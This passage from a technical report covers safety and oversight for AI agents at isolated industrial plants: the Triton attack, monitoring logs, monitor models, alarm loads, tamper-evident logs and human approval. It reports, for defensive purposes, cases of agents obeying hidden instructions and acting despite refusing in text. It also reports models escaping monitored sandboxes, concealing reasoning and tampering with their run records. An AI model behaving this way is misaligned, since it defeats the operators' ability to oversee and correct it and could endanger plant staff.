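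Attackers showed that this kind of access is possible in 2017, when they used malware called Triton, or Trisis, against an oil or petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The malware targeted Triconex, a widely used line of safety controllers from Schneider Electric. The US government links the attackers to Russia's Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (CISA, *TTPs of Indicted State Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors Targeting the Energy Sector*, 2022).

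The attackers already had access to the plant's ordinary control system and could have shut the process down from there, according to Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems*. They attacked the safety system instead, which the security company FireEye took as a sign that they wanted to do as much damage as possible. According to FireEye's account, quoted in CircleID's *Triton cyberattack causes disruption to critical infrastructure* (2017), they gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers and tried to reprogram them. Some controllers went into a failed safe state and shut the process down, which prompted the investigation. CISA reports that the plant stayed shut for several days.

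Two ordinary lapses made this easier. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* notes that the SIS was connected to the operations network, against best practice, and that a physical key on the controller was in the "program" position. SecurityWeek reports, from Schneider Electric's findings, that the malware could deliver its payload only with the key in that position. Schneider Electric also said that its system had responded correctly and that nobody was harmed.

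The manufacturer had an obvious interest in describing the shutdown as a success, but the outcome partly supports its account, since the controllers did stop the plant when something went wrong inside them. However, the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes the malware as designed to make safety systems stop working or work unsafely. FireEye traced the shutdown to a failed check between the controllers' redundant processors. If the attackers had avoided that error, the plant might have kept running normally with no working protection, and staff might have found out only when the plant next needed it.

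An agent with access to the safety workstation would already have the access that the Triton attackers had to break in to get. Even if no attacker broke in, the agent could do harm by misreading an instruction or following a hidden one. It therefore has no good reason to hold an account on that workstation. If it needs data from the SIS to explain a shutdown, a data diode can supply a copy.

Staff should also leave the controller's key switch in the "run" position and store the key elsewhere. No software can turn a physical key, so this works even against a very capable agent. After engineers change the settings, they can compare the installed program with the approved version before restarting the process. The EU Machinery Regulation requires records of some changes to safety software, but records alone won't prevent a bad change.

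### Hazards with no safety function

A SIS acts only on dangers that engineers identified and built a function for. Engineers usually look for these dangers by asking, for each part of the process, what would happen with too much of something, too little, or the right action too late. IET's guidance suggests applying these and similar prompts to AI components. For an agent on the reactor, "too late" might mean starting the cooling after the feed, and another prompt, "as well as", might mean opening the drain while the vessel fills.

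The existing analysis may have skipped such cases because trained staff would never cause them or the old control program couldn't. An agent that plans its own steps can combine permitted commands in ways nobody considered. The plant should therefore repeat the analysis before it gives an agent control, ideally with the help of someone who knows how language models fail. The draft third edition also requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions at this stage, so they should include the case of an agent following instructions hidden in a document.

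Even a thorough analysis will leave some hazards without a safety function. The risk may be too small to justify one, or no sensor may be able to detect the danger in time. For a few hazards, the plant may rely on staff to respond to an alarm, and that protection weakens if the agent also filters the alarms they see.

Slow damage is harder to catch, because each measurement can be within its limits. Suppose a vessel can withstand 10,000 pressure cycles. Under the old controls, which produced one cycle a day, it would last about 27 years. If an agent varied the pressure ten times a day to save energy, the vessel would reach its limit in less than three years. The pressure would never rise above 10 bar, so the SIS wouldn't act, and even if it closed the feed valve, that wouldn't repair a crack. The plant would need to count the cycles and inspect the metal more often.

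A process can also make a bad product without ever reaching a dangerous condition. If a dairy heats milk a few degrees too little, the equipment is still safe, but the milk may make people ill. Dairies commonly fit a valve that automatically sends under-heated milk back to be heated again. The draft of IEC 61508 also lets companies use the standard for systems that protect a product.

This works for milk because a thermometer can detect a fault within seconds. A tablet that dissolves too slowly looks normal when it leaves the press, and the fault may appear only in a laboratory test hours later. If an agent had adjusted the press, the SIS would have recorded nothing unusual, and the plant would need the agent's records to work out which batches to hold back.

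## Monitoring inside the plant and evidence that can leave it

A plant has to start keeping such records before anyone knows about a fault. If the site is isolated, its own staff also have to search and interpret them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

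### Recording, detecting and reviewing

Recording means storing data about what people asked the agent and what it did. Detecting means noticing that something in the data looks wrong, usually with software and ideally in time to act. Reviewing means that a person works out what happened and decides how to respond. A plant can easily do one without the others. Anthropic, for example, had a record of its earliest cybersecurity test incident for months before it detected the incident.

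With no provider involved, the industrial vendor is best placed to build recording into the product, and the plant's own OT engineers can run the server that stores the logs. CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. The vendor can also supply detection software, but process engineers have to set its limits because only they know what is normal for their equipment.

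Control-room staff can review alarms that might affect the process during their shift. The agencies suggest showing these alarms on the screens that staff already watch. Someone else should review the remaining alarms every week or so, preferably an engineer who wasn't responsible for buying the agent. At a small water utility, one person may do all of this, with help when the vendor's service engineer visits.

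Investigating an incident takes more data than raising an alarm. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat investigation as a separate part of oversight, alongside auditing a model before use and monitoring it in operation. An alarm about a bad command may need only the command and the state of the machine. An investigator would also want the prompt, the documents the search software inserted, the model version and the permissions in force that day.

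### Tool calls

The most detailed record of an agent's actions comes from its tool calls. The software that runs the tools can store the time of each call, the values passed, the result and the name of the person whose request led to the call. The log might show that an agent controlling a reactor's feed raised it from 40% to 55% at 02:14 after reading a pressure of 6 bar. It would also show an agent repeating one command thirty times, searching files unrelated to its task, or answering without looking anything up.

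The entries have to come from the software that carries out the calls, because what an agent writes can differ from what it does. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) describes a test of five models on 2,304 prompts, in which models refused unsafe requests in writing but still made the tool call. In some cases, a model made the call for as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

Even a complete log may not reveal misuse. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an attacker who gets a trusted agent to do things the attacker's own account can't, which leaves log entries that look legitimate. Recording the person behind each request makes this easier to spot. In another example, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. A log server that the agent can't alter would keep the evidence.

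Tool-call logs record only what an agent does through its tools. If an advising agent tells an engineer that a hot bearing is safe, it may make no tool call, so the plant has to store its answers too. An agent that found a flaw in its software and ran programs directly on the server would also leave no entries. The logs also don't show whether a tool's result was true. If the reactor's pressure sensor sticks at 6 bar, commands based on that reading will look sensible whatever the real pressure is.

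### Network traffic

A separate device that copies network traffic can catch some of what the agent's own software fails to record. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend collecting flow logs, which list which machines communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged.

Isolation makes these logs more useful than they are in an office, where an agent might contact hundreds of outside addresses in a day. The agent server in the power-station example has seven permitted connections, so an eighth would stand out. The cause could be an intruder, a contractor's laptop or a simulator someone has wired to a live controller. A large transfer from the document store in the middle of the night would also stand out.

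Flow logs don't record the contents of messages. A command to run a cooling fan at 40% goes through the same gateway as a command to run it at 60% and is about the same size. The plant could also record the contents, if it can decrypt them, but someone would still have to know which speed was right. Traffic monitoring also misses activity that stays inside the server, and a phone plugged into the server's USB port can open a link that bypasses the monitoring device.

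### Physical measurements

Physical measurements can show that something has gone wrong, whatever the cause, even if the agent's log shows no fault. In GE Vernova's bleed-valve case, the stored readings showed whether the valve had moved. On the simulated production line where a conveyor reported success without moving, a camera or a simple light beam would have detected the fault.

These measurements are most useful if the agent can't influence them. The agent should have no write access to the sensor and no part in its calibration. Staff should also be able to read the sensor without going through the ordinary control-room screens, since Stuxnet's victims saw normal readings on theirs.

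Comparing quantities that must agree is often enough to reveal a problem. Suppose the reactor draws from a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres, and the level falls by 0.3 metres in an hour, so about 3 cubic metres have left the tank. If the flow meter that the agent relies on shows a total of only 2, either the meter is wrong or liquid is going somewhere else. This check takes one line of ordinary code and works however capable the agent is.

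CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that operators start with fixed limits for safe operation and move on to software that detects subtler anomalies as they gain experience. They also propose default thresholds, so that a plant returns to ordinary automation if the AI's performance drops below an agreed level.

Measurements don't show who or what caused a change, so an investigator has to match them with the tool-call log. They may also show a problem late, since a large vessel can take an hour to warm up after a wrong command. And they don't show whether an agent has leaked a recipe to a trainee or given bad advice that nobody has followed yet.

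### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A plant that runs an open-weight model can store this text in full, whereas hosted services often show customers only a summary.

An agent's reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. For example, an agent might write that it will first raise the high-pressure alarm limit so that the alarm doesn't stop production. None of the other sources would show this until the agent changed the limit.

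Reading an agent's written reasoning is much less helpful for catching honest mistakes than deliberate misbehavior. An agent that confuses two units of pressure will probably write orderly reasoning that leads to the wrong answer. The text can also leave out what determined the action, and a model may not need to write out its reasoning at all.

AISI published new results on these weaknesses on 2 December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews the actions and reasoning of another. From tests on models before their release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some of them faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main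 figures:

- Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes.
- Recent models were better than earlier ones at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still found this hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words.
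- In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. An unidentified newer model, code-named DERWENT, reached 32%.
- In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs.

The monitor in the sandbox test had access only to actions, not reasoning. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs in which it refused to try, and the researchers used a version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign of the trends reversing by themselves.

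OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers call their measures of these two abilities imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

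A plant's small open model may be some way behind these results for now. Even so, it would be unwise to base monitoring mainly on written reasoning, because tool calls and physical measurements don't depend on the model's cooperation.

### Monitoring models that run on site

Some checks need only fixed rules, such as an alarm when a set point leaves its approved range. Others need software that can interpret language, for example to decide whether a command fits the job an engineer asked for. *guardscope* (2026) describes several kinds of such software. NeMo Guardrails lets developers program checks that run before and after each model call. LlamaFirewall looks for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, compares the agent's actions with its stated goal, and scans code that the agent writes.

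In October 2025, OpenAI released two monitoring models, gpt-oss-safeguard, whose weights anyone can download and run offline. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), each model takes a written policy and the content to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A plant could write a policy such as "Flag any change to a set point that is not part of an open work order". Because the policy is part of the prompt, staff can revise it at any time without retraining the model. TechInformed reports that the smaller version, with 20 billion parameters, fits on a graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory.

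The gpt-oss-safeguard models have modest accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%. This scoring is strict, since a model that judged each of six policies correctly 88% of the time, independently of the others, would get all six right only 46% of the time. Still, the result suggests giving the monitor one narrow policy at a time.

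A monitor also reads text that an attacker may have written. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tried to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. OpenAI ran this test in ordinary chat, which isn't the models' intended use, but an instruction hidden in a contractor's report could plausibly affect the monitor as well as the agent. OpenAI also warns that the monitor's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy it was asked to apply. An engineer reviewing an alarm might therefore see it explained by a rule that isn't in the plant's policy.

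A monitor that recognises harmful text may not recognise harmful actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that Llama Guard, a widely used family of monitoring models from Meta, judges a command that deletes every file by the surrounding text, without recognising that the deletion is irreversible. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of violations in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless cases. On a set of hidden instructions aimed at agents, it caught only 54% and wrongly flagged 10%. In a plant, the monitor would also need information about the machine's state, which the models in the light-curtain experiment had.

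*StepGuard* (2026) describes a monitor trained to check each of an agent's tool calls before it runs. The monitor lets through calls it classifies as safe and replaces the others with a message telling the agent to reconsider. The message leaves out the monitor's reasons, which gives a misbehaving agent less help in evading the monitor. The researchers examined 575 of the monitor's errors by hand. Of the 307 false alarms, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. The 268 misses were more varied, but 17.5% came from misunderstanding what a tool does or failing to recognise malicious use of it.

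Staff at an isolated plant have to maintain the agent's monitor as well as the agent itself. Attackers outside will keep finding new techniques, and the monitor won't detect them until staff carry in an update. Staff should keep a set of good and bad past commands and run them through the monitor after any change to the agent, the policy or the process. They also need to check that the monitor is still running, because a broken monitor raises no alarms, just as a working one raises none when the agent behaves well. Sending it a harmless fake violation every week would show whether it still works.

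The two models also have to share limited hardware. OpenAI writes that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches. To reduce this load, it often runs a small, fast classifier first and sends only suspicious content to the slower reasoning model. A plant could use fixed rules instead of a classifier for this first check. Ideally, the monitor would come from a different provider than the agent, so that the two are less likely to misread a maintenance note in the same way.

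### How many alarms a small team can review

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, or about one every five days. Suppose also that a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

False alarms: 1,999.8 × 0.01 ≈ 20 a day

True alarms: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 a day

Only about one alarm in 112 is real, although the monitor judges 99% of actions correctly. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the false ones take more than three hours a day, and most small plants couldn't spare an engineer for that. After a few weeks without a real problem, staff would probably start closing alarms unread. If they properly read only one in four, they would catch about 23% of the harmful actions, and even a monitor that flagged every harmful action would raise that only to 25%.

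CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. Published error rates are often worse than those in the example. With Llama Guard 3's better result, a plant would get 180 false alarms a day, and one alarm in about 1,060 would be real. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites research in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs.

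The plant can improve the odds by checking fewer actions. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 daily actions change something, the rest only read data, and all the harmful actions are among those 20.

| Actions checked | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 1 in 112 |
| The 20 that change something | 1% | 0.2 | About 1 in 2 |
| The 20 that change something | 10% | 2 | 1 in 12 |

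*StepGuard* found that monitors raise many of their false alarms on sensitive tools, so the last row is more realistic than the middle one. Two false alarms a day is still manageable. The drawback is that nobody reviews the read-only actions promptly, so the plant might learn late that someone has used the agent to collect control logic. Checking unusual searches weekly would partly close that gap.

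Even with perfect reviewers, this monitor would miss one harmful action every 50 days. The plant would depend on physical limits and the SIS for protection against the missed actions.

### Tamper-evident logs

A vendor may want evidence from the plant of how often its agent fails, and a regulator or insurer may want to check that the operator followed its own rules. Without a live connection, they have to rely on records that people carry out or a one-way gateway transmits, and they need some protection against edited logs.

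A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. With the common function SHA-256, the fingerprint is 64 letters and digits long. Changing a single character of the data gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash-chained log, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ + eₙ)

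Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and + means joining the two. If someone later changes the entry for 02:14 from 55% to 45%, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it.

Whoever controls the log server could still change an entry and recalculate the whole chain. To make this detectable, a fingerprint has to be stored somewhere the plant can't alter it. For example, the plant can give each day's last fingerprint to the vendor or a regulator. A fingerprint is short enough to read out over the phone. Anyone who later compares the log with the deposited fingerprint will notice if an entry was changed, removed or reordered after the deposit.

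This protects against tampering by agents as well as people. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that agents based on GPT-6 Astra had tried to tamper with their own run records, although their reasoning remained transparent.

A matching chain doesn't prove that the entries were true when the software wrote them, or that the software recorded everything. It also can't protect entries made since the last deposit. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the plant, but to check it, an outsider has to see the log, including its set points and staff names.

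A plant can limit that exposure by arranging the day's fingerprints in a tree, in which software combines them in pairs until one is left. To prove that an entry belongs to a day with 2,000 entries, the plant then needs to show only that entry and 11 fingerprints. A competitor could still guess a short entry, such as a set point, by trying every likely value until its fingerprint matched, so the software should add a random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint.

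### Signed models and hardware attestation

A provider can sign a model by calculating a fingerprint of the weights and encoding it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the provider released. If the plant's server records the fingerprint each time it loads the weights, an outsider can later tell which version was in use on a given day, as long as no one has falsified the record. This would help a provider that discovers a fault work out which of the model's past answers at the plant might have been affected.

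If the industrial vendor has fine-tuned the model, the provider's signature no longer matches, and the vendor has to sign the new file. The weights are only part of the agent, and a plant could run a correctly signed model with a careless prompt and far too many permissions. It makes sense to sign a list that covers the prompts, tools, permissions and monitoring policy as well as the weights. An attacker could use such a list to work out which known weaknesses to try.

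Hardware attestation gives an outsider some evidence about the server itself. It relies on a security chip that holds a private key from its manufacturer:

1. When the server starts, each piece of software calculates the fingerprint of the next one before running it, and the chip adds the result to a chain.
2. The outsider sends a fresh random number, which staff can carry in on paper or a drive.
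3. The chip signs the random number together with the final fingerprint.
4. Staff carry the answer out, and the outsider compares it with the value expected for approved software.

The random number prevents the plant from reusing an old answer. If everything matches, the outsider can conclude that a machine with that chip started with that software. An ordinary setup covers only the start-up programs and operating system, so the vendor has to extend the chain to the inference server and the weights.

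Attestation doesn't establish which machine is connected to the equipment. A plant could keep one approved server to answer attestation requests and run the agent on another. Attestation also provides little evidence of what happened after the server started, and none that the approved software behaves well. Relying on it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and an isolated site has to carry in lists of chips whose keys have leaked. The exchange reveals the server's identity and, to anyone who knows the expected values, its exact software.

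### Summaries through a one-way gateway

Sites with a one-way connection can send regular summaries to outsiders through a data diode. Software in the plant counts the day's tool calls, blocked actions, alarms and confirmed faults. It puts the figures in a holding area, where staff can check them before the diode passes them on. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend one-way transfer and audited holding areas for data that must leave OT. Staff at a fully air-gapped site could carry the same summary out on a drive.

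Fu and Gabriel list local, privacy-preserving performance measures among their future work. These measures might give GE Vernova some of the usage data it lacks. With summaries from many plants, a vendor could notice that its agent fails on the same type of question everywhere. To learn more, it would have to phone the plant or wait for the next summary.

A summary alone proves only what the plant's software reported. A low number of confirmed faults could mean the agent works well or nobody looks for faults. Adding the log's daily fingerprint makes the figures more credible, because the plant can no longer change the log unnoticed and an auditor can later recount the figures from it.

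Plain counts can still reveal secrets. An electricity trader could profit from knowing that a power station tripped an hour ago, and a sudden fall in an agent's activity might reveal it. Sending weekly totals instead of hourly ones reduces this risk. Some privacy methods add random noise to the figures, which works for 14,000 tool calls a week but would hide a rise in confirmed faults from one to three.

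Ordinary software should fill in the summary as a fixed set of numbers. The agent should not write any part of it, because free text would give a manipulated agent a way to send process settings out through the diode.

### On-site audits

An auditor in the plant can check what the other methods leave unverified. The auditor might begin by comparing the log against the deposited fingerprints, then trace the cables from the agent server, check which weights the server has loaded, and ask the agent questions with known answers.

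The auditor can check whether the log is complete by comparing it with the plant historian, which records every change to the reactor's feed. Each change should match a log entry from the agent, a person or the ordinary controls. A change with no matching entry means that the log is incomplete or that something else can move the valve.

Random samples work well for finding careless record-keeping. If one entry in 100 is wrong, a check of 300 random entries has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong entry. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, as in the monitoring example, the same size sample has only a 3% chance of including one. Auditors should therefore also look specifically at alarms, shutdowns and commands near the limits.

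An audit provides the most evidence about conditions on the day of the visit. Staff usually know when it is coming and can prepare, although they can't easily alter a log undetected once its cryptographic fingerprints have left the plant. An audit also exposes more sensitive information than other methods, since the auditor may see recipes, control logic and security weaknesses. The operator can require auditors to work on the plant's own computers and take away only their conclusions, but outsiders then have to trust the auditor.

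Choosing an auditor is also difficult. The vendor's service engineers know the product and already visit the plant, but they have an interest in a good result. An insurer or inspection company is more independent, but may have nobody who understands language models. Two auditors, one for the process and one for the AI, would probably do better than either alone.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Two EU laws require some of these records. One is the Machinery Regulation, which applies to machines that manufacturers put on the market from 20 January 2027. It requires a machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of changes to that software or its settings. Manufacturers must also enable a log of such interventions and of every version of safety software uploaded after the sale, and the log must remain available for five years after the upload.

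Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must also record data on how software-based safety systems reach their safety-related decisions, and those records must be kept for one year. It is debatable whether a language model with fixed weights counts as self-evolving. In both cases, the records are meant to show a national authority that the machine complies with the law, when the authority gives reasons for asking.

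An operator who adds an agent to an older machine may also take on the manufacturer's duties under the regulation if the manufacturer didn't foresee the change and it creates a new hazard that calls for extra protective equipment. An agent that only reads alarms is unlikely to meet these conditions, but one that controls a press might.

Once its rules for high-risk AI systems apply, the EU AI Act will require these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The assistant at GE Vernova's plants probably wouldn't qualify, because it explains events and has no protective function. The company selling a high-risk system and the operator using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. At an isolated site, this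 duty falls mainly on the operator, which usually holds the only copy.

Both laws are compatible with an air gap, since neither requires a plant to send its logs to the model's provider. But their minimum retention periods are short for harm that builds up slowly. The vessel that an agent wore out with extra pressure cycles took nearly three years to reach its limit, and an investigator would need the agent's records from that whole time.

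A plant doesn't need to delete its logs to save space. If each of 2,000 daily actions takes up 100 kilobytes, including the prompt, five years of logs come to about 365 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Staff privacy is a better reason for limits. The logs record who asked each question and when, so a plant that keeps them for years should decide in advance who may read them and whether managers may use them to judge their staff.

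## Human approval and control of changes

Logs help people find out what an agent has done, but somebody also has to be able to stop it. A plant can have a person approve each action, watch the agent and intervene, or review its actions afterwards. People often call all of these "human in the loop", although each catches different mistakes.

Suppose an agent tries to raise a reactor's feed from 40% to 55%. If the change requires approval, the feed stays at 40% until an engineer agrees. If staff are only monitoring the agent, the feed rises at once and they can lower it again. If an engineer reviews the log the next morning, the review is too late to prevent that change but may still prevent the next bad one.

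| Form of oversight | Time needed | Information needed | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | Enough to check the proposal before the process needs it | The proposed change, the machine's state, and evidence from outside the agent | Working out the right action without the agent |
| Watching | Enough to notice a problem and undo it before it does harm | Live readings and the agent's latest commands | Taking over by hand |
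| Reviewing | Regular hours set aside for it | Complete logs and the historian's records | Reconstructing what happened |

The person who approves changes also needs the authority to refuse them. An engineer who has to justify refusals to a manager, but not approvals, will soon approve nearly everything.

### A set point that has to change in seconds

Suppose the reactor's pressure is 8 bar and rising by 0.1 bar a second. In 20 seconds it will reach 10 bar, where the SIS closes the feed valve. An agent proposes cutting the feed. If the agent is as fast as GE Vernova's assistant, its proposal usually appears after about 5 seconds, but one time in 20 it takes more than 12.7 seconds. In those slow cases, someone has at most about 7 seconds to notice the request, check a second pressure sensor, decide and press a button, so anyone who approves in time has probably not checked anything.

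A rule in the PLC would suit this case better because it can cut the feed within a fraction of a second. If plant staff still want the agent to make such changes, engineers can approve a range in advance. For example, they might let the agent lower the feed to 30% but never raise it without approval. They would have days to check that range, including whether a sudden cut could cause other problems.

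Approval works for slower changes, such as a new temperature set point that saves energy over the next few hours. But conditions can change before an engineer responds. If the agent makes a request at 02:14, when the pressure is 6 bar, and an engineer approves it at 02:40, when the pressure is 9 bar, the change may no longer be safe. The software that executes the command should check the conditions again and cancel the request if they have changed. The plant also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Leaving the set point alone is usually the best default, but for some commands doing nothing is also dangerous.

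### How many requests a person can handle

Control rooms have decades of experience with software that requires people's attention. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191 set out how to manage alarms, which they define as signals of a problem that someone has to act on. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists their targets. Each console should average about one alarm every ten minutes, because a person needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. An average of more than two every ten minutes is poor. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time.

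These targets are for large plants with a central control room, and smaller sites may need to adjust them. They draw on the third edition of EEMUA 191, which EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) has replaced.

Many plants have far exceeded the alarm targets. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, control-room staff received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident. They routinely ignored alarms. According to the Energy Institute, people who face even ten alarms a minute in an emergency quickly abandon the alarm list and look for the cause some other way.

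A request for approval, like an alarm, needs someone to act, so a plant should count it as one. Even at the target rate of one every ten minutes, alarms could fill a whole shift if each took ten minutes to handle. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and asks about all of them, a request arrives every 43 seconds on average. If it asks only about the 20 that change something, it adds about 14% to the recommended daily alarm load. That is manageable on average, but the agent will probably propose most of its changes when the process is disturbed, which is also when alarms come fastest. The plant could delay non-urgent requests until the alarm flood ends, or send them to an engineer outside the control room.

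The UK's safety regulator, HSE, limits how much protection a plant can claim from a person responding to an alarm. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the alarm and the response together can count as reducing a risk up to tenfold. If a plant claims more, HSE treats the whole arrangement, including the person, as a safety instrumented system (SIS). Approving an agent's command is a somewhat different task, because the person has to spot a bad proposal instead of reacting to a dangerous measurement. This seems harder, if anything, so a plant could hardly justify claiming more protection from it.

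### Why people approve wrong advice

The clearest figures on over-reliance come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

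| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. A plant is unlikely to keep an agent that is wrong as often as these suggestions, but a more reliable agent's errors could be harder to catch. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people who monitored highly reliable automation were more likely to miss its failures, and the problem affected experts as well as novices. Even with less reliable automation, people caught fewer failures than when they did the task by hand.

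Showing the evidence next to the recommendation may not be enough to prevent bad decisions. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely patients were to need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, their performance got worse by more than 100% on the researchers' measure, even when the data on the screen didn't support the prediction.

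The evidence from plant staff is less clear. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert staff on realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. They did not find the trade-off that an earlier meta-analysis had suggested, in which more automation helps people in routine work but leaves them worse off when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the experiment wasn't a proper test of this trade-off. Trained crews may resist over-reliance better than radiologists do, but one disputed experiment is weak evidence on which to base a safeguard.

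*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that people performed better when they could see what the automation of individual components was doing. A further experiment did not reproduce this benefit for automation that carried out procedures itself, which is closer to what an agent does.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) found that AI recommendations lowered participants' reported workload and heart rates in a simulated chemical control room. The results are preliminary, and being calmer doesn't necessarily help people catch more of the AI's mistakes.

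A plant can measure its staff's over-reliance on the agent. Every few weeks, it could add a proposal that engineers know is wrong to the approval queue and block it from reaching the equipment. If staff approve four in ten of these, the plant shouldn't count approval as much of a safeguard. Staff could also write down their own diagnosis before they see the agent's, at least for changes that can wait a few minutes.

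### A 400-line program that needs a signature

An engineer who has to sign a new 400-line PLC program can take a day to review it, but the fault may be difficult to see. The longest reference program in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues has 170 lines, and models already failed about half of the tasks above 80 lines. In one failed program, the model should have moved four stored bits along by one place each, but it copied them in the wrong order, so the new first bit overwrote all four. Each line looks reasonable on its own, and a reviewer would find the fault only by tracing the values from line to line.

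An engineer's request to an agent can contain mistakes, as can the code the agent writes. Kim and colleagues asked four practitioners to review their 100 task descriptions and revised 18 in response to the comments. An engineer should therefore check the request before reading the code.

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant that keeps the engineer in charge of each step. Kersting and Benndorf, who work at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, built it for Mitsubishi controllers. Its four levels are giving advice, writing code, compiling it and installing it on the controller. The engineer starts the compiler and confirms each installation. They demonstrated the assistant on a machine that sorts chrome, red and black metal discs. It had the machine's signal lists and existing programs, but someone still had to explain where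 the discs were stored and which way the conveyor ran, and a reviewer also needs to know details like these.

The four levels go straight from compiling to installation, but a program that compiles can still behave wrongly. Kersting and Benndorf acknowledge that confirming a program works correctly requires tests on real hardware or an expert's review. They have not yet published a study with users. A plant should add a level between compiling and installation, where the program runs in a simulator that includes slow valves and failed sensors.

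A signature also means more if it covers specific statements. The engineer could sign that the pump cannot start while the outlet valve is closed, and attach the test that showed it, instead of just signing "reviewed". The signed record should include the program's fingerprint, so that nobody can install a later version under the same signature. It should also cover how the program is installed. In the disc demonstration, the engineer chose to delete the controller's stored states when loading the new program. That did no harm there, but on a reactor the new program might start without a record that a vessel is already full.

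### Management of change in the US process-safety rule

Plants handle larger alterations through management of change, the formal review they require before anyone alters equipment, software or procedures. In the United States, 29 CFR 1910.119 makes this a legal duty for processes with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, such as 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas. According to eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a plant's written procedure must address five things before any change:

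- the technical reason for it
- its effect on safety and health
- what it alters in the operating procedures
- how long it will take or last
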